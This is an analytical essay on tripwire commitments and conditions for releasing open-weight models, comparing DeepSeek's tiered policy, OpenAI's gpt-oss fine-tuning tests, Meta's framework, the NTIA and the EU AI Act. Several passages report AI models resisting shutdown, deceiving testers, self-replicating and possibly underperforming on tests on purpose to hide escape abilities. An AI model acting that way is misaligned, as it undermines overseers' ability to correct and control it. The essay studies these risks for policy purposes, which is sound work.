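Some people who want AI development to pause say that models have already passed the tripwires a careful person would have set a few years ago. In 2020, such a person might have written that developers should stop if a model seemed to deceive people or only pretended to share their goals. Models have since done things that at least look like this. On this view, companies should act as though they had made that commitment in 2020, and pause until safety researchers agree on what protection is necessary. People who hold this view think disputed evidence is enough, because companies should pause when a model looks as if it might be dangerous.

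One could reply that a tripwire from 2020 would have been a poor one. A model that deceives a tester in a contrived exercise has not hurt anybody, and Karnofsky wants each tripwire to be tied to a plausible path to catastrophe. He also expected that many of the tests of 2024 could look ill-conceived within a year or two. This reply is reasonable, but people can make it every time a model crosses a tripwire. For a commitment to mean anything, the people who make it should also write down in advance what evidence would justify moving the tripwire, such as two years of wide use without serious harm.

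The reply works less well for hacking. One of Karnofsky's six proposed tripwires is AI that dramatically speeds up the discovery of new and valuable security flaws. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for hacking. The two thresholds aren't identical, but it's hard to argue that Karnofsky's is still far away.

An if-then commitment can still work after a model passes a tripwire, but it fails if the protection doesn't follow. OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra are the kind of protection such a commitment would require, but the developer of an equally capable open model couldn't enforce them. Open models may reach that level within months, so people who hoped to agree on a rule before anyone needed it have little time left.

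### A tripwire for loss of control

Of Karnofsky's six tripwires, two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern hacking and one concerns persuasion. The sixth is AI that can do the work of the main research teams at a top AI company for about the same cost, or that dramatically speeds up AI progress in some other way. He includes it partly because very fast progress could produce systems with dangerous goals of their own before anyone knows how to detect them. None of the six is simply the ability to escape human control, and he mentions planning, coordination and evasion of oversight only in a list of further possibilities.

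Research ability is an imperfect substitute for a direct test of whether a system can evade its operators. A system could do so without being a brilliant scientist, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

A developer could write a more direct tripwire using the four stages of replication that UK AISI tests, such as a model completing all four in one attempt out of ten on a realistic network. That is at least as precise as the tripwire for weapons, and nobody has to build anything dangerous to test it. But a model that wanted to escape would have a reason to do badly on the test on purpose, whereas a model has no obvious reason to hide how good its advice about germs is.

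A tripwire for a model's tendency to resist control is much harder to write. In Fangcun AI's shutdown tests, the rate of resistance was 39% or 2%, depending on whether the model was given an explicit instruction. If the tripwire were 10%, whether the model reached it would depend on whether the test included that instruction.

The required protection is even less certain. Karnofsky wants developers to have a strong plan for preventing, detecting and countering an AI's attempts to gain power, ideally one that most alignment researchers accept. He adds that the science is young and that nobody knows when reliable methods will exist. Stelling and colleagues found that measures against loss of control were the weakest part of the 12 companies' plans to reduce risk, with a median score of 6%. Most of the companies described research they hoped to do. Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misaligned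 models exploratory and didn't say what level of risk it would accept.

So a developer that reached this tripwire might have to wait for a scientific discovery, and nobody knows how long that would take. In the sceptic's sum, *D* is then unknown and possibly enormous, rather than $2 billion. The delay would also have to cover work inside the company, because a system can escape before anybody releases it. LeCun opposes rules on research and development, so he would probably find this commitment much harder to accept than one about publishing weights.

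A narrower commitment, covering only the publication of weights, avoids some of these difficulties. Once a model is public, somebody can retrain it to resist shutdown or tell it to copy itself, so the developer can decide based on the model's abilities alone, without measuring how the original tends to behave. If the model can replicate and stay hidden after skilled testers have trained it to try, the developer keeps the weights private. This training also makes it harder for the model to hide the ability, though it may not rule that out. Somebody who believes, as LeCun does, that language models are far too weak for this would expect the rule to add little burden beyond the tests.

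## Conditions on open release that developers and governments have set

Open weights remain DeepSeek's normal practice, but the company can hold some models back under a commitment it adopted on 3 December 2026. The commitment appears in a 12-page summary of how DeepSeek manages the gravest risks from its models. The company had seemed unlikely to accept limits. In July its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that openness was an unshakeable principle and that DeepSeek would open even its strongest models, according to Russian-language accounts quoted in АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*

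The policy's status is slightly uncertain. On 4 December, 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported, without giving a reason, that the file had disappeared from DeepSeek's website. Readers had already saved copies.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model through its own service and whether to publish its weights (Exame, *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas*, 2026). It has not said that it will withhold any particular model's weights.

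The policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation here means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or a few people who make important decisions. In each area DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed ones. The fullest account of what happens next comes from 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*:

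- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest open model. DeepSeek may publish the weights after its ordinary safety tests.
- **L2:** The model equals or beats the strongest open model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse how close the model comes to its "red lines", the risks it will not accept. It must also reduce the risk, preferably with measures that still work after release, and consider releasing the model in stages. The company's ethics committee has to approve the release.
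- **L3:** The model equals or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the analysis finds a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and the company records that margin internally.

Suppose DeepSeek scores a new model from 0 to 100 in each area, with higher scores for more dangerous abilities. The numbers are invented.

| Risk area | New model | Best open model | Best closed model | Level |
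|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 50 | 80 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 45 | 55 | 75 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 40 | 45 | 70 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 72 | 50 | 70 | L3 |

DeepSeek sets the level for each area separately, and one L3 triggers the strictest rule, even for a model like the new one, whose average of 54 is far below the closed models' 74. If the red line for loss of control is at 90 and the committee wants a margin of at least 10 points, the model passes, because its score of 72 is 18 points below the line. The committee would still have to approve the release, as it must for any model at L2 or L3, according to Liu.

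A score of 85 for loss of control would leave a margin of only 5, and DeepSeek would have to keep the weights private. According to Inc. Russia, it could then postpone the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities. It might also sell access through its own service. In reality, DeepSeek compares the red line with the risk that remains after its precautions, which is harder to quantify than test performance.

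### What happens when rivals improve

The boundaries between the levels depend on other companies' models, so they rise as those models improve, while the red lines are supposed to stay fixed.

Suppose the red line for cyberattacks is also at 90. A year from now, another company publishes an open model that scores 95, and DeepSeek's next model scores 92. DeepSeek's model is past the red line, but it is weaker than the strongest open model, so it is L1 and doesn't need the red-line analysis designed to catch such models. DeepSeek might still withhold it, because the company says it will not go ahead with any release whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable.

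DeepSeek could reply that its model adds little risk when people can already download a stronger one. That may be true of a single release, but twenty in a row could together add more than a little. 程 reports that DeepSeek estimates a model's cumulative contribution to a danger as well as its marginal one, which partly addresses this problem. A simpler remedy would be to run the red-line analysis on every model, including those at L1.

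The comparison with closed models can make DeepSeek too cautious. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the reference models as leading closed models accessible through an API. Suppose such a model would score 80 on hacking but refuses so many requests that DeepSeek measures 55. A new model that scores 60 would then be rated L3 instead of L2, and DeepSeek would demand a documented margin for it even though it is well behind the real leader. This mistake adds some analysis for DeepSeek but is less serious than the one at the lower boundary.

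Fixed red lines also need clear thresholds. DeepSeek has five red lines, two of them more specific than the broad area of chemical and biological risk would suggest, and 观察者网 reports that it modelled them on a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Each takes account of where a model runs, who might cause the harm and what the model would enable them to do. But DeepSeek sets no numerical limits. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that DeepSeek says the red lines rest mainly on expert judgement. A committee eager to publish a model could therefore decide that it falls short of a red line when another committee would disagree.

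### Who checks DeepSeek's decisions

The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Liu reports that it can also invite outside experts when needed. The people who test a model work separately from those who manage its release. That should make it easier for testers to report problems, but the company still makes the final decision, and it gains from publishing the model.

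Each model's public documentation has to name the risks that DeepSeek assessed, summarise the results and explain the decision to release. ChinaTechNews notes, though, that DeepSeek does not promise to publish the full analysis of the safety margin. For an L3 model, a doubtful outsider would need that analysis to be persuaded.

In December 2024, DeepSeek joined 16 other Chinese companies in promising to test for severe threats and be open about what their models could do (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*). A year later it released V3.2, and Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found that the model's documentation didn't mention any safety tests before release. DeepSeek may have run some privately. An unnamed source had told the South China Morning Post in 2025 that the company tested for frontier risks internally (*DeepSeek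 evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*).

Other Chinese developers have also published few safety results. Actualno cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, of which 3.6%, or about 31, came with published safety results. DeepSeek's promise to explain every release would be a large change if the company keeps it. DeepSeek did commission Concordia AI's shutdown test, whose results were unflattering.

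The policy covers loss of control more fully than one would expect from a defender of open models, given LeCun's arguments. DeepSeek tests whether a model has a dangerous ability, whether it tends to use it, and whether precautions can make up for that. Liu gives the example of a model that can deceive people but has no inclination to. This distinction is useful for a model on DeepSeek's own servers but less reassuring for one whose weights are published, because somebody can retrain that model and change its inclinations.

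DeepSeek's tests without its hosted filters are clearly better than tests of the public chatbot. But without the filters, the model still has whatever refusals it learned in training, and users can remove those too. A model might score 40 without filters and 65 after a skilled team has retrained it for hacking. If the limit is 60, whether the model passes depends on which version DeepSeek tests.

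For now, the policy probably requires little sacrifice from the company. Its models have trailed the leaders by months, so many of its releases would fall into the lower levels. The company won't have to choose between the policy and a profitable or prestigious release until a model reaches L3.

### What OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers retrained the model to try to make it as dangerous as they could, then tested the result. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this method, which they call malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

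They did this in two fields. For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating a biological threat and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve security exercises in which it had to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. They then compared the retrained models with other open and closed ones.

The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High level of danger in both fields. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss.

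OpenAI therefore asked whether the model was dangerous by a standard set in advance, and whether it was more dangerous than what people could already download. These questions are separate in DeepSeek's L1. A company that asks only the second can release a model at any level of danger, as long as its competitors have already released one that is equally dangerous.

The test is good evidence of what a well-equipped team could have done with gpt-oss in 2025, because OpenAI knew the model better than any outsider and had plenty of computing power. The test is weaker evidence of what people will do with the same weights in 2028, when they may have better training methods. OpenAI also didn't try to retrain the model to evade its operators, so the test provides little evidence about loss of control.

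### Meta's Frontier AI Framework

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, while LeCun was still its chief AI scientist. Meta first identifies catastrophes it wants to prevent, then works out what abilities someone would need to cause them. One such catastrophe is an automated attack that takes over a company's well-protected network from start to finish. Another is the spread of known biological or chemical weapons to people with little or moderate skill.

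Meta itself decides how much a model would contribute to such a catastrophe and how to respond. If the model would significantly help somebody towards one, but not enough to carry it out, Meta rates the risk as high and does not release the model until it has reduced the risk. If the model would "uniquely enable" the catastrophe and Meta can't prevent that in the planned release, Meta rates the risk as critical and stops development.

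LeCun's employer, Meta, thus accepted a condition on building models as well as on releasing them. This shows that a company could champion open weights and still set a point at which it would stop, though it doesn't show that LeCun agreed with the condition. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

The word "uniquely" creates a difficulty similar to DeepSeek's L1. Suppose three companies have each published a model that can take over a well-protected network. If Meta then released a fourth, it would not be unique, although the danger would be just as real as before the first one came out. Meta could still rate the risk as high, but it would have to decide whether the model gives "significant" help to attackers who already have three others.

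The 2025 framework covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A model that could copy itself and resist shutdown would not reach either of the framework's thresholds unless it also helped with one of those threats. This omission fits LeCun's view that loss of control is not a serious prospect for current models, but if he is wrong, Meta has no rule for handling it.

Some Chinese companies have tried to change their models so that they can still publish them. Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have announced similar measures for their advanced models. This approach keeps most of the benefits of openness if the reduction lasts. Testing whether it lasts would require the sort of retraining that OpenAI did.

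### Two proposals from outside the open camp

In his July 2026 reply to the open letter on open weights, Amodei called for testing all sufficiently capable models, both open models and closed ones like Anthropic's. This requirement doesn't amount to a ban on open weights, and DeepSeek's policy shows that a company can accept testing and remain committed to releasing them.

Supporters of open models still have reason to ask who would set the tests. Failing a test would also hurt an open developer far more than a closed one, because there may be no lasting safeguard to add to published weights. Whether that is unfair depends on how dangerous the model is, since the open developer wants to release something it couldn't later control.

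The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, has proposed giving developers legal protection in exchange for releasing models openly on a schedule. Most of the other policies use prohibitions rather than rewards.

A delay between releasing the closed and open versions of a model could help computer security a lot. In the earlier hospital example, software makers and the slowest hospitals together needed 67 days to write and install a fix, so a six-month delay would leave nearly four months to spare. The delay would help much less against a biological threat if a vaccine took years.

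The legal protection, however, gives developers one less reason to test carefully, because they can't be sued for the results of a release. A date alone is also a poor trigger for release, since a model could become more dangerous before that date as people find better ways to retrain similar models. The exchange would work best if the protection applied only to models that had passed a test shortly before the scheduled date.

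### Waiting for evidence in the United States

An executive order by President Biden told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study AI models whose weights are widely available. In its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the NTIA concluded that the evidence at the time did not justify restricting open weights, but did not rule out the need for restrictions in the future.

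It recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks, evaluate it against thresholds, and act if the evidence warranted it, which could include restricting access to some weights. The study covered loss of control because the executive order's definition of the models included those that could evade human control through deception.

This approach is close to what a reasonable defender of open models might want. It puts the burden of proof on those who favour restriction and doesn't assume that models will stay weak. But a restriction may come too late. Open models have recently matched the hacking abilities of closed ones after four to seven months. If the government needed two months to confirm a dangerous ability in a closed model, three to draft a rule and two to hear objections, the process would take seven months. By then an equally capable open model might already be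 out, and the rule could affect only later models.

The government could save time by agreeing on the thresholds and drafting the rule in advance. But the NTIA's report was only a recommendation, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for it.

In August 2026 the US government set out a framework for testing advanced models that reportedly leaves out Chinese open-weight models. If so, the gap is large, because most leading open-weight developers are Chinese. The government can't easily make a Chinese company submit a model before release. It can test the weights once they are public, as it did with Kimi K3 in July, and warn American companies about what it finds. This helps defenders, but it isn't a condition on release. An American open developer could also complain that it faces tests that its main competitors avoid.

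### The European exemption and its limit

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give information to companies that build on the models. Developers who publish their weights and other details under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both requirements, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

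The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties don't forbid open release. But if a developer finds a severe risk, has no lasting safeguard against it and publishes the weights anyway, it may have trouble showing that it has reduced the risk.

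The EU AI Act ties systemic risk to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer can dispute this presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that number as posing systemic risk. So the EU, too, has a threshold that moves with the leading models, alongside a fixed one that measures training computation rather than danger.

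The fixed number can miss strong models. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters in use for each token, times the number of tokens. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is a third of the threshold. DeepSeek built R1 on V3 with comparatively little further training, and R1 was only about four months behind the leading closed model at release. Ng's objection to rules based on computation therefore has some merit, though the Commission can partly address it by designating smaller models.

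The Act covers loss of control. Its preamble mentions models that copy themselves and problems of control, and its accompanying voluntary code lists nearly the same four risks as DeepSeek's policy. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, though a developer that has published the weights could not fully comply.

These duties mostly don't apply to people who modify models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally counts as the developer of a new one only if the change took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. The rule spares the many small companies that adapt models for harmless purposes, but it means that when testing a model, the original developer has to anticipate what others will do to it.

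China's government has expressed similar worries but set looser conditions. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the second version of a national AI safety framework, which covers the misuse of open models and loss of control. The framework is not binding, but it may indicate what later standards will require. Actualno reported that the third version, from September 2026, warned that the strongest models can get around their safeguards and resist shutdown.

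### Where the conditions agree and conflict

| Policy | What triggers it | What follows | Who decides | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 2026 | Matching the best open or closed models in a risk area | More checks, then a documented safety margin | Company committee | Covered |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, 2025 | A planned open release | Harmful retraining and comparison with other models | OpenAI | Not tested by retraining |
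| Meta, 2025 | Significant help towards a listed catastrophe | No release, or no further development | Meta | Not covered |
| NTIA, 2024 | Sufficient evidence of risk | Possible restrictions | US government | Within the study |
| EU AI Act | Abilities like those of the most advanced models | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Developer, under the Commission's supervision | Covered |

Each of these policies permits the open release of ordinary models but treats sufficiently dangerous ones differently. None relies on the claim that language models will stay weak. DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI also accepted that a developer should examine a model before anyone uses it, which is hard to reconcile with Ng's view that safety can be judged only in an application.

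Europe, DeepSeek and Meta disagree about which models are dangerous enough to restrict. A model that needed only 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train but was better at hacking than any closed model would keep its exemption in Europe until the Commission designated it. DeepSeek would place it at L3, and Meta would probably withhold it. Europe would impose extra duties on a harmless model that needed 2 × 10²⁵ operations, but both companies would easily approve it.

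A more serious conflict arises because some developers judge the risk of their models relative to other companies' models. Suppose Meta holds back a model that scores 85 on hacking, DeepSeek holds back one that scores 88, and the strongest open model scores 50. Then a company with no policy publishes a model that scores 90. DeepSeek's model drops from L3 or L2 to L1 without any change in its abilities, and Meta can argue that its own model no longer adds much risk. The third company's careless release could lead both to publish models they had judged too dangerous a month earlier.
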